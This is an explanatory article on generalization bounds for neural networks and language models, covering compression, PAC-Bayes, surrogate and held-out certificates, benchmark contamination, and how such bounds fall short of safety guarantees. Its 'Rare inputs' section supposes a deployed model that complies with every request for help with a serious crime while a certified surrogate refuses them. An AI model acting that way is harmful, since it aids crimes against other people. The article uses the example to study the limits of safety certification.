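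The task was to recognize hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With no context, the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" had a complexity penalty of 39.6 nats. A short handwritten introduction describing the text to follow as a prompt for detecting hate speech lowered the penalty to 26.9 nats. A search for the prompt with the best bound then found "Is this hate speech?", with a penalty of 17.4 nats. A long prompt optimized only for accuracy had a penalty of 83.3 nats, and its bound was vacuous.

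The best bound on the error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, computed from 160 examples. That is barely better than guessing between two answers, and the measured test error was 11.2%. A prior learned from successful prompts in an earlier run gave a looser bound, 69.5%. The theorem requires separate data for the earlier run, but Madras and colleagues don't describe using any.

They also didn't compute a held-out bound. If they had chosen the prompt using 80 of the 160 examples and tested it on the other 80, Hoeffding's margin would have been 12 points. The bound would then have been about 23%, assuming the error stayed at 11.2%. The PAC-Bayes bound would have been better only if choosing the prompt with half the data had tripled its error.

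### Certifying and explaining

A held-out bound is the better way to certify a particular network whenever the team can spare enough examples for a test. It gives a tighter guarantee, and did so even with 30 examples. It also takes less work and applies to ordinary networks with fixed weights. A learned prior is worth considering when labeled data are so scarce that withholding some would make the network noticeably less accurate, and the team is willing to accept a looser guarantee to avoid that loss.

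An explanation of why a network works can help predict which changes to the data or training would make it stop working. A held-out score doesn't provide this, because it is equally valid whether or not anyone has an explanation. Bounds with a prior fixed in advance tie generalization to something researchers can examine, such as the length of the network's description. Lotfi and colleagues tested this link by shuffling pixels and labels.

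Learned priors explain only part of why a network generalizes. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that if a network generalizes because of favorable properties of the data, a bound has to capture those properties to explain the generalization. Their bounds capture how well the final weights can be predicted from an early part of the data. This describes the later stages of training but doesn't explain why the early stages produce a network that already generalizes.

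## How were nonvacuous bounds obtained for large language models?

The best compression bounds for image models came from networks that fit into a few kilobytes. Language models were harder to bound because they have far more weights, their loss has no upper limit, and neighboring words in a text aren't independent. Researchers solved these problems in several steps between 2023 and 2026, most of which also changed what the guarantee covers.

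### One document, one example

For a 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an OpenAI design with 124 million weights, from scratch on about eight million web documents from OpenWebText. They treated each document as one example and measured its average loss in bits per token.

To cap the loss, they used prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

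$$p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the next token, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it, $p_\theta$ is the model's original prediction and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Every token gets a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss can't exceed $\log_2(V/\alpha)$. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap is 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A smaller $\alpha$ adds less to the loss but raises the cap, which increases the penalty. Because $\alpha$ counts as part of the model's description, Lotfi and colleagues could choose it after training.

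They made the description short with a method they call SubLoRA, which combines random-subspace training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A full update to a $768 \times 768$ matrix has 589,824 entries, while two thin matrices of rank 4 have only 6,144 between them. SubLoRA generates these entries from a much shorter list of numbers, $w$:

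$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

As in the image networks, $\theta_0$ and $P$ are chosen at random and then held fixed, so the file contains only the quantized $w$ and a few settings. The table gives the loss in bits per token.

| Training method | Bound | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
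| Random guessing | 15.62 | – |

SubLoRA made the bound nonvacuous but also made the model much worse. Its loss of 10.53 bits corresponds to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for ordinary training, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The model needed a short description because there were only eight million examples. With that many examples, a penalty of 1.4 bits per token, for instance, allows a description of about 16 kilobytes.

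The bound depended on the structure of language. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on top-1 error rose from 96.4% to a vacuous value. They also computed bounds for models with up to 849 million weights and concluded that larger models generalize better, but the evidence for this is thin. The larger models' bounds were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, barely below the 12.12 for GPT-2 small, and the top-1 error bounds didn't consistently improve with size.

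### Counting tokens instead of documents

A training set has far more tokens than documents, but tokens aren't independent, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) used martingales instead, which don't require independence.

Take one token in the training text, keep everything before it, and imagine redrawing the token from the true distribution of continuations. The expected loss on the redrawn token, minus the loss on the actual one, is zero on average, whatever the earlier text was. The running sum of these differences is a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings over a series of fair bets, where the gambler may set each stake after seeing the earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits such sums in the same way that Hoeffding's limits sums of independent quantities.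 Adding a union bound over models gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_h(X_i)\mid x_{<i}\big] \;\le\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_h(x_i) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}} \quad\text{for all } h.$$

Here $\ell_h$ is the loss of model $h$, $\Delta$ is the range of the smoothed loss, and $m$ is now the number of tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, over 1,000 times the number of documents, so a description can be over 1,000 times longer for the same penalty.

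In exchange, the guarantee became narrower and doesn't cover new contexts. The left side of the formula is an average over contexts that occur in the training text, with only the next token redrawn. If every context determined its next token, redrawing would change nothing, and the bound would give no information beyond the training loss. Lotfi and colleagues argue that real text is far from this extreme. Using LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, they estimated that the next token still varies considerably even after hundreds of tokens of context.

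They also found that an estimate of the left side was about 98% correlated with accuracy on other language tasks. But the comparison included only four sizes of GPT-2. Larger models did better on nearly every measure, so almost anything that improves with size would be highly correlated with accuracy.

The larger budget made SubLoRA unnecessary. An ordinary GPT-2 small, quantized after training, had a bound of 7.61 bits per token on OpenWebText and wrote coherent text. The SubLoRA model's token-level bound was 10.49. Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens in the training text. The best of these looked only at the previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits, about the same as SubLoRA's.

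The same approach gave nonvacuous bounds for LLaMA2 models quantized to 2 bits per weight, using Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing on Amber gives a loss of 14.97 bits, and the bound for LLaMA2-7B was 4.28 bits. For LLaMA2-70B, the paper's main text gives a bound of 6.39 bits and its appendix gives 6.14. The error rates listed with the first figure match the appendix's results for the chat version of the model, so 6.14 is probably correct.

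The larger model has a worse bound because its description is longer. At 2 bits each, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, which makes the square root in the formula 0.20. If the loss ranges over about 18 bits, the penalty is 3.6 bits per token, compared with 1.1 for the 7-billion-weight model. The larger model's lower training loss doesn't make up the difference.

Chat versions also had looser bounds than the originals, for instance 4.54 bits instead of 4.28 for LLaMA2-7B. The bound covers only the prediction of web text, and tuning a model for dialogue makes it worse at that task.

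### Using the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality allows for the full range of the loss on every token, even if the loss rarely varies that much. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived an inequality that also uses the variation observed in the data. They bound the same quantity, the expected loss on redrawn tokens in training contexts. The gap between it and the training loss is at most

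$$\mathcal{C}\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + \text{quantization gap}.$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss on each token differs from its average under the model's own predictions. The third term accounts for the effect of smoothing, and the last is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. The main improvement is that the first term multiplies the loss range by $\mathcal{C}$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$, which makes the term smaller when $\mathcal{C}$ is below 1.

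Finzi and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. If each weight takes 3 bits, $\mathcal{C}$ is $3\ln 2/20 \approx 0.104$, which they round to 1/9. They take both $\Sigma$ and the quantization gap to be about 0.1. In nats per token, the four terms are then:

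- $\mathcal{C}\ln V \approx 11/9 \approx 1.22$
- $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} \approx 0.1/3 \approx 0.03$
- $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} \approx 0.47$
- quantization gap $\approx 0.10$

The total is 1.8 nats, or 1.7 without the rounding. Azuma's inequality would have required about 2.5 nats in place of the first two terms. With a training loss of 2 nats, the guaranteed loss is at most 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing.

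More training text per weight would reduce the gap. At 1,000 tokens per weight, the same formula gives about 0.2 nats, assuming rounding the weights does no more harm than before. Half of that would come from the quantization gap.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data are public. They quantized the weights to 4 bits and computed the bound at 99% confidence, leaving out the largest model because it didn't quantize properly. The bound fell as the models got larger, as did the training loss, the variation and the quantization gap. But the two largest terms, $\mathcal{C}\ln V$ and the one due to smoothing, stayed the same because the number of bits per training token was fixed.

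To argue that these terms should shrink too, they estimated how much information training puts into the weights. The estimate is based on sending the training text to someone who has the same untrained model. Both sides train on each token after it arrives, so tokens take fewer bits to send as the model improves. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the text with the finished model, is an estimate of the information in the weights. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so larger models should contain less information per training token. The estimate was larger than the quantized file size for every model they tested, and if the trend continued, it would become smaller only at around 20 to 30 billion weights. It is also not a strict upper limit, so bounds that use it are projections rather than certificates.

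*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity with a dictionary of features instead of counting weights. Its bound for GPT-2 small was 14.84 bits per token, just below the 15.62 of random guessing, and became vacuous when the sample shrank from 200,000 to 32,000.

### Bounding accuracy after reinforcement learning

We can infer little about whether a model solves problems correctly from a guarantee about its next-token loss. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gave lower bounds on the accuracy of a model's complete answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems or code with unit tests. The model writes an answer, the program assigns a reward, usually 1 or 0, and training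 makes rewarded answers more likely.

Because the model picks its tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Averaging over every possible answer is intractable. Zhu and colleagues used the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. The model gives each token $v$ a score $s_v$, and a temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. If we add independent noise $\xi_v$ from the Gumbel distribution and choose

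$$\arg\max_v\,\big(s_v/\tau + \xi_v\big),$$

each token comes up with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so we can treat it as part of the input. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the usual union bound applies.

Let $m$ be the number of training prompts. Evaluating a model on all of them would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues drew $m_0 = 4{,}096$ at random and generated $n = 64$ answers for each. If $\hat A(h)$ is the accuracy of these answers and $L$ is the length of the model's description in bits, the true accuracy $A(h)$ satisfies

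$$A(h) \ge \hat A(h) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}} - \Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + 2\ln L + \ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, the first penalty is 2.2 percentage points. The second depends on $L$, so the model's description again has to be very short.

They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights, and described only how training changed it. Training a tiny update directly with reinforcement learning works poorly because one reward for a whole answer is a sparse signal. They therefore used three stages:

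- They trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA update of rank 64.
- They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student wrote the answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. The student's update used TinyLoRA, which adjusts just 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network and expands them with fixed matrices.
- They rounded the resulting 3,984 numbers to five levels and compressed them.

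The penalty depends only on the final update, so the teacher's size adds nothing to it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on math, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into SQL, a database language. The bounds were 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format, since the checkers for general knowledge and SQL accept answers only in a particular form.

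The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average. An ordinary LoRA update of rank 1 gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

### How few bits the update may use

We can turn the formula around to find the longest update that keeps the second penalty below a chosen value $\varepsilon$. With 64 answers per prompt, and ignoring the small logarithmic terms,

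$$L \approx 2.3\,m\,\varepsilon^2.$$

To keep the penalty to ten percentage points, the update can use at most about one bit for every 44 prompts. With the 456,285 math prompts, that is about 10,400 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes. Above roughly a million bits, or 130 kilobytes, the bound on math accuracy is vacuous even for a student that gets every training problem right.

The table compares these limits with the update sizes that Zhu and colleagues reported. The last two columns come from putting those sizes into the formula at 95% confidence.

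| Domain | Prompts | Limit for a 10-point penalty (bits) | Actual update (bits) | Penalty for the update (points) | Total gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 456,285 | 10,400 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 11,500 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 10,000 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| SQL | 2,544,390 | 58,000 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

The longest update, for SQL, takes less than one kilobyte. SQL still has the smallest gap because it has over five times as many prompts as any other domain.

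### The pretrained model as a free prior

An update of a few hundred bytes can be enough because the base model is part of the prior. Anyone who already has Qwen3.5-4B needs only the update to reconstruct the student, so the 4 billion original weights don't count toward $L$. Even at one bit each, they would take up nearly 4,000 times the million-bit limit for math. The bound therefore covers what the student gained by building on the base model's abilities with a small update, but not how the base model learned those abilities.

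In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) shrank the update much further. They adapted guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, using as few as 792 labeled examples. On an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers, their smallest update stores one 2-bit number per layer and a single 16-bit scale, 80 bits in total. On BeaverTails, a dataset of 300,567 examples, the upper bounds on error ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. Ordinary LoRA updates on the same dataset took 0.8 million to 28 million bits and gave vacuous bounds.

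These bounds are still loose when data are scarce. With 792 examples and an 80-bit update, the error bound would be about 8% even if the judge made no mistakes on those examples. If the judge made no mistakes on 396 held-out examples, the bound would be below 1%.

Leaving the base model out of the complexity count is valid only if the base model is independent of the sample used to compute the bound. If the base model had memorized the answers to all the training prompts, the student would score 100% on them with almost no update. The formula would then give a bound close to 100%, although the student might fail on every new problem. A held-out test would be equally misleading if the base model had memorized the test questions.

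This risk is realistic for math. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from an earlier generation of the same family, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer benchmark. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also reports that Qwen models recalled older math benchmarks well but the newest not at all.

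Wu and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 but didn't reliably improve it on newly generated arithmetic problems. They conclude that the random rewards helped the model retrieve memorized answers. A bound that counts only the update can't distinguish this from learning to solve problems.

Qwen3.5-4B could have been trained on the math prompts Zhu and colleagues used, because they come from a collection published in 2024 and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. The findings above don't establish that it was trained on any of their prompts. In their blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu, Alur and Kang state that the prior must be chosen independently of the training data, but they don't list contamination among the limits of their work.

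The base model can be independent of the prompts even if it was trained on other problems of the same kind, just as a data-dependent prior can be learned from a separate part of the sample. The safest approach is to collect or generate the prompts after the base model is finished.

A team could also draw prompts at random from an existing pool after the base model is finished. The draw is independent of the base model, even if the model was trained on the whole pool. But the guarantee covers only further draws from that pool, not new problems, and memorized answers count as successes.

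The bounds for quantized LLaMA2 models don't have this problem. Their penalty counts the size of the entire compressed model, so they remain valid even if the model had memorized part of the evaluation text. The penalty already includes the space that memorized text takes up in the weights.

### Other domains and larger models

Zhu and colleagues state that their main bound fails when the deployed model faces a different kind of task from the one it trained on. They give a separate bound for a new domain, which requires a sample of prompts from it and a program that can check the answers. This is a held-out bound with an allowance for random decoding, so the student must not depend on that sample. With $m'$ prompts and $n'$ answers to each, the margin is

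$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}.$$

With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points. In the original domain, setting aside 4,096 math prompts, less than 1% of the total, would have given the same margin instead of 10.9 points.

Testing each student on the other three domains gave twelve lower bounds on accuracy, nine of which exceeded the base model's accuracy. The math student improved in every other domain, and its bound on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The SQL student's bound on math was 4 points below the base model's accuracy. All twelve bounds were nonvacuous, but that is a weak requirement for tasks where random guessing almost never succeeds. For students trained on other domains, the guaranteed accuracy on SQL was always below 13%.

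The bounds for reinforcement learning cover models with up to 4 billion weights and those for safety judges up to 8 billion, while some openly available models have hundreds of billions. A larger base model doesn't by itself make the bound looser, because its weights don't add to the bound. Zhu and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that updates this small can preserve the benefits of training at that scale.

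## Does the guarantee cover the model that is deployed?

Zhu and colleagues' bounds for reinforcement learning cover a student model with a tiny update, rather than the more accurate teacher it imitates. Most other nonvacuous bounds also cover a changed version of the trained network. Dziugaite and Roy added noise to the weights, and Zhou and colleagues pruned and rounded them. The changed version can perform worse, as with the first certified language models, which wrote ungrammatical text. A team that accepts the loss of accuracy can deploy the changed version and keep the guarantee. A team that deploys the original needs a further argument, because these theorems don't limit how much the two versions may differ on new data.

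### From a cloud to one fixed network

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average risk of networks drawn from the posterior, so some of those networks can have a much higher risk. For Dziugaite and Roy's network, the bound on the average is 16.1%, and Markov's inequality still allows up to half the networks to have a risk of 32.2% or more. The bound doesn't limit the risk of the network at the center of the posterior, because a single point contributes nothing to the average.

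The bound covers a majority vote over the cloud of networks, which is a fixed classifier. If the vote is wrong on an input, the right answer got at most half the votes, so at least half the networks were wrong. The vote's risk is therefore at most twice the average risk. For a linear classifier with two classes and Gaussian noise, the vote always matches the classifier at the center, because the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Langford and Shawe-Taylor used this symmetry in 2002, according to *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021). Deep networks lack it because noise in one layer passes through the nonlinear layers above.

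For deep networks, the usual argument relies on margins. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out its general form. Suppose the noise is so small that it never moves any class score by more than $\gamma/4$, whatever the input. The margin then moves by at most $\gamma/2$. Wherever the fixed network $h$ errs, every noisy copy has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$. On a training example, a noisy copy can have such a small margin only if the margin of $h$ is at most $\gamma$. Applying a PAC-Bayes bound that counts margins up to $\gamma/2$ as errors gives

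$$R(h) \le R_{\gamma/2}(Q) \le \hat R_{\gamma/2}(Q) + \text{penalty} \le \hat R_{\gamma}(h) + \text{penalty}.$$

Reducing the noise increases the divergence, which weakens the bound. If a weight starts with the prior's noise, halving its standard deviation adds 0.32 nats to the divergence. Doing this to all 471,000 weights of Dziugaite and Roy's network adds 150,000 nats, and with 55,000 images the error bound is then at least 93%. If we reduce the prior's noise to match, the divergence is the squared distance between the two centers divided by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the common standard deviation, so halving $\sigma$ quadruples the divergence.

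### Proving stability on new inputs

The noise has to be so small because the margin argument must hold for the worst possible input, which brings back the product of layer norms. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, require only that, for each input, most draws of the noise hardly change the output. They can check this on the training data, but they can't assume it holds for new data, so they prove it one layer at a time.

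Each layer is stable under certain conditions, for example that its output isn't too large. If an input meets the conditions for the earlier layers, noise barely changes the quantities in the next one. Nagarajan and Kolter then apply a PAC-Bayes bound that counts an input as an error if it breaks the next layer's conditions. This shows that most new inputs meet those conditions too, and the proof repeats this step layer by layer until it reaches the margin. The final bound covers the original network, without noise or compression, and no longer contains the product of norms.

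One unrealistic condition is that the input to every hidden unit must be well away from zero on every training example, so that noise can't switch the unit on or off. In practice a few inputs are always close to zero, and the smallest one determines how much noise the theorem allows. In tests on MNIST with 40 units per layer, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than earlier norm bounds for networks of moderate depth. It grew by a factor of 1.57 per layer, compared with 2.15 for the earlier bounds, so at 28 layers it was the lowest, but still vacuous. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) questions the benefit of derandomized bounds, since Rademacher complexity gives finer bounds for fixed models.

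### Drawing one network and keeping it

A simpler approach is to draw one network from the posterior and deploy that network permanently. Bounds for a single draw are called disintegrated, and Viallard and colleagues trace them to work from 2007. The proof is short. Let $Q_S$ be the posterior that a fixed procedure produces from the sample $S$. Weighting each network by $P(h)/Q_S(h)$ turns an average over the posterior into one over the prior, which doesn't depend on the sample:

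$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_S}\!\left[\frac{P(h)}{Q_S(h)}\,e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\right] \le 2\sqrt n.$$

Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h)\big) \le \frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac{Q_S(h)}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right].$$

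The average of $\ln (Q_S(h)/P(h))$ is the KL divergence, so a guarantee for one fixed network is typically only slightly looser than one for the average over the posterior. If the prior and posterior have the same noise and the divergence is 5,000 nats, the logarithm typically varies by only about 100 nats from draw to draw. A team can draw ten networks and keep the best, as long as it divides $\delta$ by ten, which adds 2.3 nats.

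But the drawn network still has noise in its weights. Reducing the noise brings it closer to the trained network but also loosens the bound. In one set of experiments by Viallard and colleagues, cutting the noise variance by a factor of 100 raised the divergence from about 720 to 7,600 nats. One of the older disintegrated bounds rose from 4.8% to 25.5%, although the test error stayed below 1%.

Viallard and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and doesn't vary between draws. For Gaussians with equal noise, it is twice as large as the KL divergence, but it is easier to minimize during training. With the smaller noise, their bound was about 1.1%. They got this by keeping the posterior close to a prior learned from separate data, so the result is nearly a held-out test of that prior.

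*A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives bounds for single classifiers that are up to twice as tight as those of popular alternatives, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. Bazinet and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work for stochastic networks with more than two classes.

### Certifying a stand-in

Bazinet and colleagues leave the deployed network alone and certify a second model, the surrogate. Let $f$ be the deployed network and $h$ the surrogate. If $f$ is wrong on an input, then either $h$ is wrong too or the two give different answers. Averaging over the distribution gives

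$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr[f(x) \ne h(x)].$$

Any of the earlier methods can bound the first term. The second term doesn't involve the right answers, so unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate it. If neither model has seen these inputs, the disagreement rate is an ordinary held-out average, and the size of $f$ doesn't matter.

Suppose the surrogate's risk is at most 3% and it disagrees with the deployed network on 100 of 10,000 new inputs. The binomial tail bound limits the true disagreement rate to about 1.3%, so the deployed network's risk is at most 4.3%. If each of the two bounds holds with 99% confidence, their sum holds with 98% confidence.

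The inequality is loose when the deployed network is better than its surrogate. The models' disagreement rate is at least the difference between their error rates, so the sum can't be lower than $2R(h) - R(f)$. Improving the deployed network without changing the surrogate can therefore raise the bound. With more than two classes, the sum also counts twice any input on which the models make different errors.

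The table gives Bazinet and colleagues' upper bounds on the error of ordinary trained networks, at 99% confidence.

| How they certified the surrogate | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Compressing an add-on to a pretrained network | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, with a pretrained network | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9 | 57.1 |
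| *Measured error of the deployed network* | *0.5* | *5.8* |

Pick-to-Learn selects a small set of training examples from which anyone can rebuild the model, so the list of examples serves as its description.

In the CIFAR-10 compression experiment, the surrogate's error bound was 20.2%. The bound for the deployed network was 14.9 points higher, to account for its disagreement with the surrogate. The deployed network therefore had a much weaker guarantee, even though it made fewer than half as many errors as the surrogate. The lowest bounds on both datasets came from surrogates certified by a held-out test.

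Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement between the surrogate and the deployed network on about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, without using their labels. If they had used the labels to test the deployed network directly, an error of 5.8% would have given a bound of about 6.5%. On MNIST the bound would have been about 0.7%. The surrogate is useful when labels are scarce and unlabeled inputs are plentiful, because all the labeled examples can then go into training the deployed network.

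A team may also train the surrogate to imitate the deployed network on the unlabeled inputs. The description of the surrogate then counts in both terms. Bazinet and colleagues tried this with two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using a loss with a maximum of 0.18. For DistilBERT, the test loss was 0.012 and the bound was 0.059. For GPT-2, which is about twice as large, the test loss was 0.010 but the bound was 0.152, not far below the maximum.

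The disagreement rate is useful even when neither model has a bound of its own. Exchanging $f$ and $h$ in the same argument shows that their risks differ by at most the disagreement rate. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of both review classifiers to 4 bits and proved that this changed the error rate by at most about two percentage points. This guarantee is practical for a team that has tested one version of a model and wants to deploy a cheaper one.

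### A bound on the unmodified network

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* reports bounds for 30 ImageNet networks, the largest with 645 million weights, without a surrogate or any change to the networks. The method divides the space of images into $K = 200$ regions and counts the training images $n_i$ in each. The bound is the training error plus two terms. The first is roughly

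$$\sqrt{\left[\frac12\sum_{i=1}^K\Big(\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)^2 + \sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}\right]\ln\frac{1}{\delta_1}},$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta_1$ are failure probabilities. It is smallest when the images are spread evenly over the regions. The second grows with the number of regions that contain images. At 95% confidence, the two terms add 36.7 percentage points if the centers of the regions are random images, and 26.5 if they come from clustering ImageNet's validation images. Perfectly even regions would still add about 26. The lowest bound is 30.0%, for a large vision transformer with a test error of 20.3%.

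These terms don't depend on the network, so the method ranks networks only by their training error. With random regions, the bound for that transformer is 40.1%. The bound for a RegNet, another type of image classifier, is 42.2%, although its test error is only 11.8%.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels shows that a bound like this can't be valid for networks trained on the same images. Randomizing the labels doesn't move any image to another region, so the two terms stay the same. Their network had a training error of 4.8% on random ImageNet labels, so its bound would be about 41.5%, but its test error was 99.9%.

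The mistake is in Than and Phan's proof, which holds the model fixed and then treats the examples in each region as fresh draws, whose average loss equals the model's true loss there. This is correct if the model is independent of the examples. But a model trained on those examples may have memorized them, so once we know the model, they are no longer fresh draws. The method's regions also came from clustering the training set, a separate problem that Bazinet and colleagues noticed. The current version of Than and Phan's paper requires the regions to be chosen independently of the training set, but this doesn't repair the proof.

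The theorem also holds for held-out data, but it is much looser there than Hoeffding's inequality. With as many held-out images as ImageNet has training images, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.1 percentage points, compared with the theorem's 26.5. Even the 50,000 validation images used to produce the better regions would be more useful for testing the transformer directly. That test would give an upper bound of 20.9% on its error, provided nobody had used the images to choose the network.

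Than and Phan also examine how errors are distributed over the regions. Across six networks, a weighted sum of regional errors has a correlation of 0.986 with test error, but they computed the regional errors on the validation set, so the sum is largely another way of adding up test errors. It is more informative that the networks often made large errors in regions with very few images, since these errors have little effect on the average.

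### Rare inputs

Two models can also agree on nearly every input but differ on every input of some rare kind. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for help with a serious crime, and a certified surrogate refuses every such request. The deployed model could comply with all of them and still agree with the surrogate on 99.9% of prompts.

The surrogate inequality also applies to harmful answers, if a reliable checker can recognize them. The deployed model's rate of harmful answers is at most the surrogate's rate plus the rate at which the checker's verdicts on the two models differ. If the surrogate's rate is provably below one in 100,000 but the verdicts may differ on 1% of prompts, the deployed model's rate is only guaranteed to be below about 1%. Showing with 99% confidence that the verdicts differ on at most one in 100,000 prompts would take about 460,000 randomly drawn prompts with no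 differences. If the deployed model gave no harmful answers on the same number of prompts, that would establish the same limit on its rate of harmful answers without a surrogate.

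## What must a safety guarantee say that a generalization bound does not?

A bound on average error doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from disastrous ones. If a theorem limits a model's error rate to 6%, every error could be a catastrophe and the theorem would still be true. We can instead set the loss to 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, but the acceptable risk is then far below 6%, and proving a bound that low takes far more examples.

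### No failures in n trials

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and we test it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. It gets through the test without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. If $p$ is larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, the chance of a clean test is below $\delta$. After a clean test we can therefore conclude, with confidence $1-\delta$, that

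$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0, so the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that a model fails at most once in a million uses takes 3 million trials with no failures. Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit about 700 times higher from the same test.

A bound computed from the training examples needs more data still. The union bound gives a model with an $L$-bit description only a share $2^{-L}$ of the failure probability $\delta$. If the model had no failures in training, the limit becomes

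$$p \le \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The table compares a safety guarantee with a generalization bound. Its example is the 80-bit update that Lamb and colleagues found for a safety judge, which is one of the shortest descriptions used in a generalization bound.

| Highest failure rate | Clean held-out trials | Clean training examples, 80-bit update | Failures allowed per billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
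| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 58,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 58 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 58 billion | 1 |

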